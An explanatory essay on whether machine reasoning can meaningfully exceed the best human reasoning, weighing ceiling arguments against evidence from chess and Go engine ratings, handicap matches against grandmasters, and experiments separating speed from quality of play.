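# Is there a human-level ceiling on reasoning? Evidence from chess, Go and machine-found proofs

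## What is the claim that reasoning has a human-level ceiling, and how can it be tested?

The ceiling thesis is the claim that limits shared by people and machines keep machine reasoning from being meaningfully better than the best human reasoning. People who hold it mostly grant that computers are faster than people and easy to copy, but they deny that a computer could ever surpass the best human thinker by as much as a human surpasses a dog. Much of the debate over artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, depends on whether the thesis is true. If it is, such an AI may be impossible, and machines may only be able to do what people already do, but faster.

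Chess, Go and mathematics are good places to test the claim because their results can be checked. In most of life nobody can say for certain who reasoned better, but the rules of a board game determine who won. In mathematics, a proof assistant can determine whether an argument is valid. This is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Machines have beaten the best people in all three fields. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, as the economics writer Noah Smith notes in his newsletter, Noahpinion. The dispute is about what the machines' lead consists of.

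### Versions of the thesis

The best-known version of the claim comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that intelligence has no agreed measure that would rank different species on a single scale, so they compare power instead, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have vastly more power than their remote ancestors did, with nearly the same biology, because they have more knowledge and better tools. AI is, in their view, another such tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think a machine should be compared with a person who also has machines, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI".

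Chess is an awkward case for them, which they discuss only briefly. They write that people have limits, notably speed, and that "this is why machines dramatically outperform humans in domains like chess". They concede that a person who teams up with an engine (a program that plays chess or Go) can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think most work doesn't require a fast series of calculations. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. In many other fields, such as forecasting and persuasion, they think people's error is already close to the lowest possible.

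The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting, so it would be odd if they had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that he had missed their premise. Their claim is about trained people with good data and software, and the lowest achievable error can itself fall as data and training improve. They say chess is different because "loads of computation can give AI a decisive speed advantage" there. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published in the newsletter, Narayanan still argues that their framework holds unless and until some discontinuity arrives, for instance through AI that improves its own design.

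The reply to Alexander is coherent, but if the human side may use any tool, it may use a chess engine. A novice who copies an engine's moves plays exactly as well as the engine, so no machine could beat the human side by much, and the contest would no longer measure anyone's reasoning. For chess to be informative, the person must play without an engine but with pencil, paper, a second board and plenty of time. The argument then reduces to the claim that machines lead because they are faster, which could turn out to be false.

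François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the word "intelligence", whereas Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, asked for a definition that would let researchers compare systems with one another and with people. In posts from March 2026, quoted by Noahpinion, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning roughly how much general skill a system gets out of a given amount of experience. He compared raising this ratio to making a ball rounder, where past some point further polishing hardly shows. He grants that individual people fall a little short of the bound, and that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

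Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet, that working memory is the weak point here. A person can write down 500 variables in a notebook but can relate only about seven of them at a time, so she will miss a pattern that exists only across all 500. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that biologists with supercomputers had worked on for decades. But the example also supports the other side. Biologists now use AlphaFold, so it counts as part of the human side by Narayanan and Kapoor's accounting. Anything a computer does with 500 variables also consists of small steps that a person could in principle copy out by hand, though she would need an absurdly long time and might get the right answer without knowing why it was right.

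The physicist David Deutsch starts from the idea that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, and draws the bolder conclusion that people can explain anything that has an explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper did before them. This is because brains and computers are both universal, meaning that each can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and storage. If the gap is instead one of kind, which no automation could close, then some of the world can't be explained, and Deutsch considers that idea no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He guesses that a true AI would be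 a person in the same sense, with no higher level above it.

This argument relies heavily, probably too heavily, on the remark about the supernatural. A universal computer runs the programs it is given, whereas an explainer has to come up with the explanation, and the mathematics of universal machines does not guarantee that anything with the first ability has the second. Real brains also have finite memories and limited lifetimes. Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion concerns what people can reach eventually. It allows for a machine that finds in an afternoon, in few steps, what people would have found in four centuries.

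Another approach is to study the problems instead of brains. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the venture capital firm Pebblebed, complains that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical meaning. Computer scientists do define hardness technically, by the number of steps any program needs to solve a problem. Finding the shortest round trip through a long list of cities seems to be hard in this sense, and a cleverer solver faces the same difficulty. The strict result depends on P≠NP, an unproved conjecture that nearly all specialists believe. "If P≠NP, that holds for every possible reasoner," Raye writes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued similarly that in prediction, small uncertainties about the present grow as one looks further ahead, until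 more computing power no longer helps.

Even if all this is true, it does not prove the ceiling thesis, because a limit that applies to everyone may still lie above the best human performance. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a preprint by Kaj Sotala, makes this point against Lawrence, arguing that prediction has limits but that it does not follow that people are near them. The argument from hardness therefore also needs the premise that headroom, the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible, is small. Complexity theory alone does not show that it is.

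Another argument for a ceiling is based on how language models learn. A model is trained to predict the next word of text that people wrote. If it did this perfectly, it would imitate those people perfectly, mistakes included, so one might expect its reasoning to level off where theirs does. Few researchers state the argument this bluntly. Chollet came close in June 2024, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that language models are "basically this big interpolative memory", meaning that they store examples and fill in between them. But he was explaining why he had built a test that resists memorisation, which is a narrower point than a ceiling for all machines. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a blogger's survey of such arguments, describes a cruder version, that a model can only regurgitate bits of its training text, and rejects it because models have already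 proved new results in mathematics.

A program that only imitates people can still outperform them. If three chess players each find the right move 70% of the time and err independently, a program that learns to play whatever most of them would play finds the right move about 78% of the time. (Real players share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller.) The argument from imitation does not apply to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play (games against itself), starting with little more than the rules. Nor does it apply cleanly to a language model that practises against a proof assistant, because the proof assistant marks each attempt right or wrong without reference to any human proof.

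### Speed, scale and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, describes it as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The guide compares the three kinds to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. Bostrom thinks that any of them could eventually produce the others, so all three could bring about the same things in the long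 run, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

Bostrom classified whole minds, but narrower terms are more useful for a single task, such as winning at chess. A speed advantage means doing the same steps in less time. A scale advantage means doing more total work, through more attempts, copies or memory. A quality advantage means getting better results from the same number of steps.

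Speed and scale are easy to run together, because a fast computer and a large one both get through more work in an hour. The reading guide has a simple case that separates them. Somebody who works at ten times the normal speed will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. Scale pays when the attempts differ from each other and something cheap can recognise success. If one attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

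1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of a proof, and five hundred give more than 99%, provided that a proof assistant can identify the correct one. If p is zero, no number of attempts will produce a proof. This may be why informed people disagree so much about the value of running more agents, and each side could be right about different problems. Smith regards the ability to run more and more AI agents in parallel as the most obvious advantage machines have, while Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents will bring dramatic gains.

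Judging quality also requires deciding which steps to count. AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing millions of games against itself, many more than any grandmaster plays in a lifetime. Its judgement is a quality advantage if one counts only the steps taken during a game, but a good part of it is scale if one counts the training too. The ceiling thesis, in Narayanan and Kapoor's version or Deutsch's, is about how good reasoning can get, so it is natural to count only the steps during play. Chollet's conversion ratio instead measures how much a system gets out of its experience, so a program that needs millions of games to overtake a grandmaster could win every match and still have the worse ratio.

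### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine relies on evaluation and search. Evaluation estimates how good a position is without looking further ahead. Early engines mainly added up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a rook worth 5, and adjusted for factors like king safety. Most strong engines now use a neural network to evaluate positions. Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move.

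Suppose White has two moves to consider. One captures a pawn with a rook, and the other shifts the rook to an open file. Judged on the spot, the capture looks better: it leaves White a pawn up, for an evaluation of +1.0, against +0.3 for the quiet move. Now let the engine look one reply further. After the capture, Black can take the rook with a pawn, which leaves White a rook down for a pawn (−4.0), or can ignore it and move the king (+1.0). After the quiet move, Black's two replies lead to +0.2 and +0.5. A sensible opponent picks whichever reply is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lower of its two numbers, and White should choose the higher of the results:

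max( min(−4.0, +1.0), min(+0.2, +0.5) ) = max(−4.0, +0.2) = +0.2

The engine plays the quiet move. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

Each position the engine examines is a node. The example has six, two after White's moves and four after Black's replies. An engine that began with the quiet move could skip one, because once it has found that Black can take the rook, the capture is already worse than +0.2 and the king move no longer matters. Skipping nodes in this way is essential because, with about thirty legal moves in a position, one move by each side leads to some 900 positions, two moves each to about 810,000, and three each to more than 700 million. Even with skipping, the number of nodes grows exponentially, so a computer ten times as fast looks far less than ten times as far ahead. Programs like AlphaZero also have a policy network, a neural network that proposes moves from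 the position alone, and the search then uses most of its nodes on the promising ones.

An engine can get stronger in two ways. Faster or larger hardware lets it search more nodes, and a better evaluation or policy network lets it get more out of each node. If the evaluation in the example had registered that a black pawn guarded the square, it would have scored the capture at about −4.0 immediately, and the engine would have found the right move with two nodes instead of six. Both kinds of improvement look the same in game results, but the ceiling thesis depends on the difference between them, because extra nodes are a matter of speed or scale and a better evaluation is a matter of quality.

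However, nodes are an imperfect unit. A large neural network may do far more arithmetic on each position than a simple evaluation does, so two engines with equal node counts may have done very different amounts of work. And nobody can count very precisely how many positions a grandmaster considers.

### Elo ratings

To say how large a lead is, chess players use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. When one player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d, the formula for the average number of points that player should take from each game is

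expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64%. Over a hundred games, that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses or 28 wins and 72 draws, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
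| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The table follows the rule that every 400-point difference in rating multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score ten points for each one the weaker player scores, and a player rated 800 points higher is expected to score a hundred.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding a thousand points to every player's rating would not change any predicted result. Ratings from a pool of engines can therefore be compared with grandmasters' ratings only if enough games connect the two groups. Ratings also don't measure how close a player is to perfect play. A player rated 100 points above the world champion might be nearly perfect or far from it. For positions with few pieces, play can be checked directly against a tablebase, a database that holds the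 exact result of every such position.

### What the versions predict

If engines beat people at chess only because they are faster, an engine limited to as many positions as a person examines, perhaps a hundred before each move, should lose its lead. A person given enough time should also catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of chess implies something close to this. The experiment with extra time is harder to run fairly, because people tire and forget, and they need notes and a board for trying out moves to use the extra hours well.

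If scale alone explains a system's success, the system should need many attempts, most of which fail. A system that proves a theorem once in a thousand tries should look ordinary when it gets a single try. In mathematics, the number of failed attempts therefore matters as much as the proof, but laboratories have less reason to publish that number.

If quality matters, an engine should still lead a human when both take the same number of steps. Quality and speed may well both contribute to the lead, but Elo points can't be divided cleanly between them, because a good evaluation makes each additional position examined more useful. Suppose an engine led the world champion by 800 points at full strength and by 200 when it could examine only a hundred positions. Quality would seem to account for a quarter of the lead, but that share could change if quality were removed first instead of computation.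 The lead at equal steps is a safer measure, since any lead above zero means that speed doesn't explain all of the engine's advantage.

If the argument from hardness is right and the ceiling is at human level, the best players should already choose nearly perfect moves wherever a tablebase can check them, and engines should gain little from further computation once they reach that level. If the argument from imitation is right, programs that learn from human games should stall near the level of the best players, but programs that learn by self-play could surpass it.

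Deutsch's argument implies that people can come to understand whatever machines find, given time and help, whether or not they can beat them. A discovery that no expert could understand after long study would count against him. If people can understand what machines find in chess, that would be weaker evidence for his argument than it looks. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, suggests that chess may be a bounded domain, where even superhuman play is still chess and a spectator can follow AlphaZero's games. He is less sure about Go, where AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol might have been beyond the terms experts then used, or might have been a new style they could learn.

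These tests bear little on what some believers in a ceiling claim. Smith suspects that people are near the theoretical maximum at drawing patterns from sparse data and at everyday judgement, but he expects AI to overtake Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, in mathematics. He suggests that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion also quotes, puts mathematics and programming among the subjects where a reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts and check the result. He thinks most of what matters is different, and that new facts there come only from contact with reality. Both men could accept that a machine leads in chess and mathematics through the quality of its reasoning alone, and still keep their views about everything else.

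## How far above the best players are chess and Go engines?

The best chess engines are rated roughly 700 to 1,200 points above the highest rating a human has reached. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in May 2014, and lists from 2026 put the top engines anywhere from about 3600 to about 4100. Because the lists differ by about 500 points, they give only a rough measure of the lead. Matches in which the engine starts with a handicap measure it more directly, and their results differ from what the ratings suggest.

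### Chess ratings since 1957

The first complete chess program, from about 1957, seems to have had a rating near 800, a beginner's level, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by the research group AI Impacts. (The figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it.) AI Impacts estimates that programs passed the best person about 49 years later, in 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tested programs by playing them against one another on ordinary computers. The human record at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2851.

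Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts notes that winning the match did not make it the higher-rated player. The score was 3½ to 2½, so a draw in the last game would have tied the match. Deep Blue also ran on hardware that IBM had built for it. The best program on the SSDF list that year was rated only 2418.

| Year | Top program on the SSDF list | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 |
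| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2418 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 |
| 2015 | Stockfish 6 | 3334 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3586 |

From 1984 to 2020 the top rating rose by 1,942 points, an average of 54 a year. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, was the first to pass 3600. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists it at 3610 after 297 games. By the end of that year the top rating had fallen to 3586, and the SSDF stopped publishing its list.

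The volunteer group CCRL still tests engines. In May, the free engine Stockfish 17.1 led the blitz list of CCRL (2026) with a rating of 3792, in games where each side has two minutes plus one second per move. The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19, which they released in September 2026. Stockfish has won twelve seasons in a row of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). In the 2026 final it beat the newcomer Reckless by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

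To see what such ratings would mean for a person, take an engine with a rating of 3652, which is 770 points above Carlsen's record. The Elo formula gives the person an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(770/400)) = 1 / (1 + 84.1) ≈ 1.2%

A score of 1.2% is about one point in a hundred-game match, for example two draws and 98 losses. Nobody has played such a match, so the figure is an extrapolation, and it depends on several assumptions that could be wrong.

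### Why the gap is uncertain

The rating comparison is weakest between engines and people, because engines play millions of games against one another but hardly ever play a strong grandmaster on level terms in a serious game. In January 2026 Yves De Billoëz asked on TalkChess, a computer-chess forum, how Stockfish could have almost 3800 points in blitz and only 3600 in slower games. John Kominek, who runs his own engine experiments, answered in the same thread, *Real engine ELO*, that the blitz and slower-game rating lists are unconnected pools of players. Each list may rank its own players correctly, but nothing ties its ratings to those on the other list or to human ratings.

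The SSDF tried to tie its list to human ratings, and nearly all its corrections were downward. Between 1985 and 2000 it repeatedly lowered the whole list, by about 280 points in total, including 100 points in 2000 because the top programs were rated too high compared with people. It made no such correction afterwards, so Rybka's 2902 depends on a calibration that was then six years old. An error of 100 points would move the date of the crossing by only about two years. An error that grew with every new generation of engines would matter more for today's ratings.

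There is some reason to suspect that engine ratings overstate the lead over human players. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Kai Laskos used a rule of thumb that one CCRL point is worth about 0.7 of a point on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, with the two scales meeting at 2800. By that rule, an engine rated 3600 would have a FIDE rating of 3360, which is 478 points above Carlsen's record, and the human player's expected score rises to 6%. Taken at face value, the 3792 rating from the blitz list gives a lead of 910 points and an expected score of about half a percent. Kominek adds that stronger human players also do worse against much weaker opponents than the formula predicts.

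An engine's rating also depends on the starting position. CCRL keeps lists for chess variants that shuffle the pieces at the start, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant and 3829 in another. The program is the same on both lists, so the 264-point difference does not reflect an improvement in its chess.

Draws distort the scale in the other direction. Suppose an engine can draw 80% of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, and loses the rest. It scores 40%, and the formula converts a score of 60 to 40 into a lead of 70 points, so games between the two could never put a perfect player more than 70 points ahead. On the CCRL blitz list, the leading engines draw between 75% and 90% of their games, so a small gap at the top does not show that the engines are nearly equal in skill.

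Kominek found a case of this when he had several versions of Stockfish play copies of themselves with larger or smaller node budgets. The ratings of the older versions, 10 and 11, rose past 4000 as their budgets grew, while those of the newer versions levelled off at around 3600. Yet he is sure that at equal nodes the old version "would get walloped" by the new one. The newer versions could always draw from some starting positions, even against copies with much larger budgets, which kept their ratings close together. The older versions kept losing to their stronger copies, which pushed the top ratings up.

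TCEC's organisers deal with draws by starting games from unbalanced openings, and each engine plays both sides of each opening. Stockfish won the 2018 final against an engine called Houdini with 20 wins, 78 draws and 2 losses. In the 2026 final it had 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. Both results give Stockfish 59 points out of 100, and so the same Elo difference, though the games were almost certainly quite different. Another approach is to replay every drawn game until one engine wins and to rate only the wins and losses. A contributor to *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* says that gains then no longer shrink as the engines get more time.

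### Matches at odds

Chess players have long measured large differences in strength by having the stronger side give odds, meaning that it starts without a piece or a pawn, or a few moves behind. If an engine and a person score about equally under a handicap, the handicap measures the engine's lead. This method doesn't require a link between the human and engine rating pools.

In January 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played four games against the engine Komodo, with 45 minutes each plus 15 seconds per move. Kaufman announced a different handicap for each game in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*. In the first two games Komodo started without its f-pawn, once as Black and once as White. In the third Komodo started without a rook and Nakamura without a knight, which Komodo evaluated as a 1.44-pawn advantage for him, according to ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo*.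 In the fourth Nakamura had three free moves before the game began. He drew the first three games and lost the last. A game record that lucasart posted in *Nakamura vs. Komodo* lists Nakamura's rating as 2787 and Komodo's as 3368. The Elo formula predicts that Nakamura would score about 3% at those ratings without handicaps, compared with the 37.5% he scored with them.

A knight seemed to be too large a handicap for an engine to overcome against a grandmaster. In April 2020, David Smerdon played six games against Komodo, which started each one without a knight, at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that Smerdon lost the first game after blundering in the opening and won the other five, although about three quarters of the predictions beforehand had favored the computer. Smerdon exchanged pieces and closed the position. He wrote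 in *Knight Slays Dragon* that the pawn structure in the last game left no tactics in the position, and so no chances for Komodo.

Four years later Leela played another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, at the same handicap and time limit. It won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). That gave Leela 15 points out of 18, compared with Komodo's one out of six. If the two grandmasters were equally strong, Leela's result was about 560 Elo points better than Komodo's, in a period when ratings at the top of the SSDF list hardly changed.

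Most of the swing probably came from changing the engine's objective. A player who is a knight down loses against perfect replies whatever she plays. An engine that assumes perfect replies will therefore rate a tricky move little higher than a dull one, and it may trade pieces, which makes the person's task easier. Leela's developers trained networks specially for odds games and changed the search to allow for an opponent's mistakes. The grandmaster Sadler explains that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with the older search method, Leela's play improved up to about 800 nodes per move at queen odds and about 20,000 at knight odds. Beyond that, it began to resemble ordinary engine play, which is weaker at odds. A new method added about 150 points against people online.

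These results therefore partly measure how well an engine exploits human error, and only partly how well it plays chess. They are still useful for comparing machines with people, because people really do make these errors. Engines could give larger handicaps than the 2020 match had suggested.

Since then the handicaps have grown, and even a knight is no longer enough in blitz. Grandmasters from the world's top 50, including Fabiano Caruana, played about 180 blitz games against Leela at knight odds, drew about 15% and won none. A forum member noted in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura grew visibly frustrated in his own match because Leela avoided trading pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to create Komodo, now runs the Leela odds programs on his home computers. In early 2026 he offered $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive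 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and in many games players struggled to win endings in which they were only a piece ahead.

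People do much better with more time. In November 2025 strong players in Jerusalem played Leela at classical time limits, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. Leela started most games without a rook. It won 18 of those 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In blitz at the same handicap, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance rating had been 2909. Its rating was therefore about 600 points lower when only the humans had more thinking time, roughly twenty times as much.

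This is close to the extra-time experiment needed to test the ceiling thesis, but the blitz and classical opponents were different people, and many of those in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. Extra time clearly closes much of the gap but not all of it, since masters with 90 minutes and an extra rook still lost more games than they won against a program that moved almost instantly. Kaufman estimates that an even match in classical chess would need a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. The evidence at knight odds is thin, but the grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a match at that handicap against an earlier version of Leela, with two wins, one loss and five draws. He had an hour plus 30 seconds per move.

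If Kaufman is about right, Carlsen, given an extra knight, would beat the best odds engine in a slow match but would lose heavily without the knight. So at classical speed, the engines' lead over the very best players is worth more than a pawn or so but less than a knight. In blitz, their lead over nearly everybody is worth at least a rook.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Around the following New Year, a stronger version, playing online as Master, won 60 fast games without a loss against many of the world's best professionals. Fast games favour a machine, but in May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, three games to none with three hours per player.

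DeepMind published ratings for different versions of AlphaGo in *Nature* in October 2017. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3739, Master 4858, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by self-play, 5185. The best professionals were rated around 3600 on a comparable scale. A lead of about 1,500 points implies that the human would win about one game in 5,600.

Nobody could check that figure with games against people. Ratings can drift upwards without limit when programs play only each other, so the DeepMind team included AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui to tie the scale to human play. The scale's link to human ratings therefore depends on a handful of games. KataGo, a program David Wu first released in 2019, shows how far the drift can go. Its strongest networks have passed 13,000 points on a scale that starts near zero with a network that has learned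 nothing. Those networks play only other networks, so their ratings don't show how much stronger they are than people.

Handicap games are again a better guide. In Go, the weaker player places extra stones before the other side moves. In January 2018 Ke Jie took two stones against Fine Art, an engine made by the Chinese company Tencent, and resigned after 77 moves. Lee Sedol did better against the Korean engine HanDol in December 2019, winning a game with two stones before losing an even game and a second game with two stones. There have been too few public handicap matches to be sure, but the best professionals seem to need about two stones, perhaps slightly more, for an even contest with the best engines. Before AlphaGo, professionals guessed they would need three or four stones against a perfect player.

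The gap between the best Go engines and the best human players is two handicap stones, or more than a thousand Elo points. A strong amateur may need more stones than that against a professional. Both figures can be right, because top players make so few large mistakes that a small, steady advantage decides almost every game. If "meaningfully better" refers to results, winning practically every game must count. Someone who holds the ceiling thesis could point to the two stones and say that the machines are only slightly better, but it seems strained to call a player equal who needs a handicap each time.

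### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

In a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten described a graph of computer chess ratings from the 1980s onwards as "remarkably linear". The ratings had risen only linearly even though computing power had grown by about 60% a year over the same period and algorithms had also improved exponentially.

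Felten was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one at an ever faster pace. If designing machines is like chess, so that the rate of improvement depends only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly like T × log T. That is barely faster than a straight line, so there is no explosion. He claims only that machine design could plausibly work this way, and that people who believe in the explosion need to explain why it doesn't.

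The argument depends on Elo being the right measure of output, and Elo is a logarithmic scale. The SSDF's ratings rise in a straight line on that scale, by 54 points a year. Each year's gain multiplies the ratio between a program's expected score and that of any fixed opponent by 10^(54/400), or about 1.36. By this measure chess strength also grew exponentially, by 36% a year against 60% for computing power, and the ratio increased about 72,000-fold from 1984 to 2020. If output is instead measured by the percentage of points scored against a fixed opponent, the curve flattens out just below 100%, however much the program improves.

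Felten's graph still shows a kind of diminishing return. If equal gains in rating require multiplying the inputs by equal factors, then each further hundred points takes more computers, electricity or programming effort than the last hundred did. The graph doesn't show how much a hundred points is worth. That depends on what the points are used for, and in a contest with a winner and a loser, a small edge may matter a great deal. The graph also doesn't show how a designer's rating, if designers had ratings, would translate into better designs.

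Chess engines kept improving at a similar rate after they passed the best human players. The top SSDF rating rose by 58 points a year from 1984 until 2006, when Rybka passed the human record, and by 48 points a year from then until 2020. If people and machines shared a limit near the level of the best grandmasters, progress should have slowed sharply around 2850. It did slow after 2020, but about 700 points above that level, and draws may account for much of the slowdown.

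The top rating has risen less steadily from year to year than the long-term trend suggests. It jumped by 303 points in 2008, then fell slightly over the next four years. The jump came with a new version of Rybka, but the SSDF also switched that year to a much faster test computer with four processor cores. The list alone is not enough to tell how many of the 303 points came from the program.

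## How much of the chess engines' lead comes from faster computation?

New engines usually arrive with new computers, so a rating list can't show how much each contributes. Researchers and hobbyists have tested the two separately by slowing modern engines down to the pace of old computers, running old engines on modern computers, and repeatedly doubling an engine's thinking time. They found that Stockfish must examine far more positions than a person to play like a world champion, but only a tiny fraction of the number Deep Blue examined.

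### A modern engine on an old computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke (2020) asked how well Stockfish 8 would have played on the computers of the 1990s. He ran about 10,000 games in which it faced slower copies of itself and a series of older engines, which linked the results to known ratings. He slowed Stockfish by limiting the number of nodes it could search in a game, but left its memory unchanged. He then used old benchmarks to estimate which computers could have searched that many nodes in the time allowed at a tournament.

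At full speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. On a Pentium II, a 1997 home computer processor, it would still have had a rating of about 3000, so it could have beaten Kasparov that year without a supercomputer. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, about 2850, only at 68 million instructions per second. That is the speed of a 486, a desktop processor from 1994, and roughly 1,500 times slower than the speed of 2019 computers.

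Deep Blue did much more computation for about the same strength. Its builders report in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) that it had 480 specialized chess chips and averaged 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of the 1997 match, or about 23 billion positions in three minutes, the time for one move. The team had seen too little evidence that an engine could safely skip unpromising moves, so Deep Blue examined every sequence to a depth of about twelve half-moves (six moves by each side) and followed forcing lines further.

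Even Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov came only partly from speed. The version that lost to him by 4 to 2 in 1996 already searched 50 to 100 million positions per second. The team decided that this search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch improving how the machine evaluated positions. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) still expected faster chips to bring Deep Blue's strength to the desktop, and thought that a single chip searching 30 million positions per second might be enough to beat the world champion.

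Stockfish turned out to need far less computation. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated his experiment in more detail and moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. By interpolation from his results, Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2850 at about 83,000 nodes per move. The new date looks like a mistake, because he seems to have looked for a computer that could search that many nodes per second, which would leave only one second for each move. With three minutes per move, Stockfish needs about 460 nodes per second, and by his benchmarks a 386 processor from 1989 could search 1,000.

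A real computer from 1989 would have had very little memory, which would have weakened its play, though perhaps only modestly. In tests that the Stockfish project lists under *Useful data*, a later version lost about 48 points in one-minute games when the testers cut its memory for stored positions from 64 megabytes to one.

An independent experiment gives a similar node count. The blog post *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports more than 110,000 games played with Stockfish 13 and uses the older engine Fruit, rated 2830 on the SSDF list, as a link to human ratings. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to beat Fruit. A four-core desktop from 2020 searches that many nodes in about a hundredth of a second.

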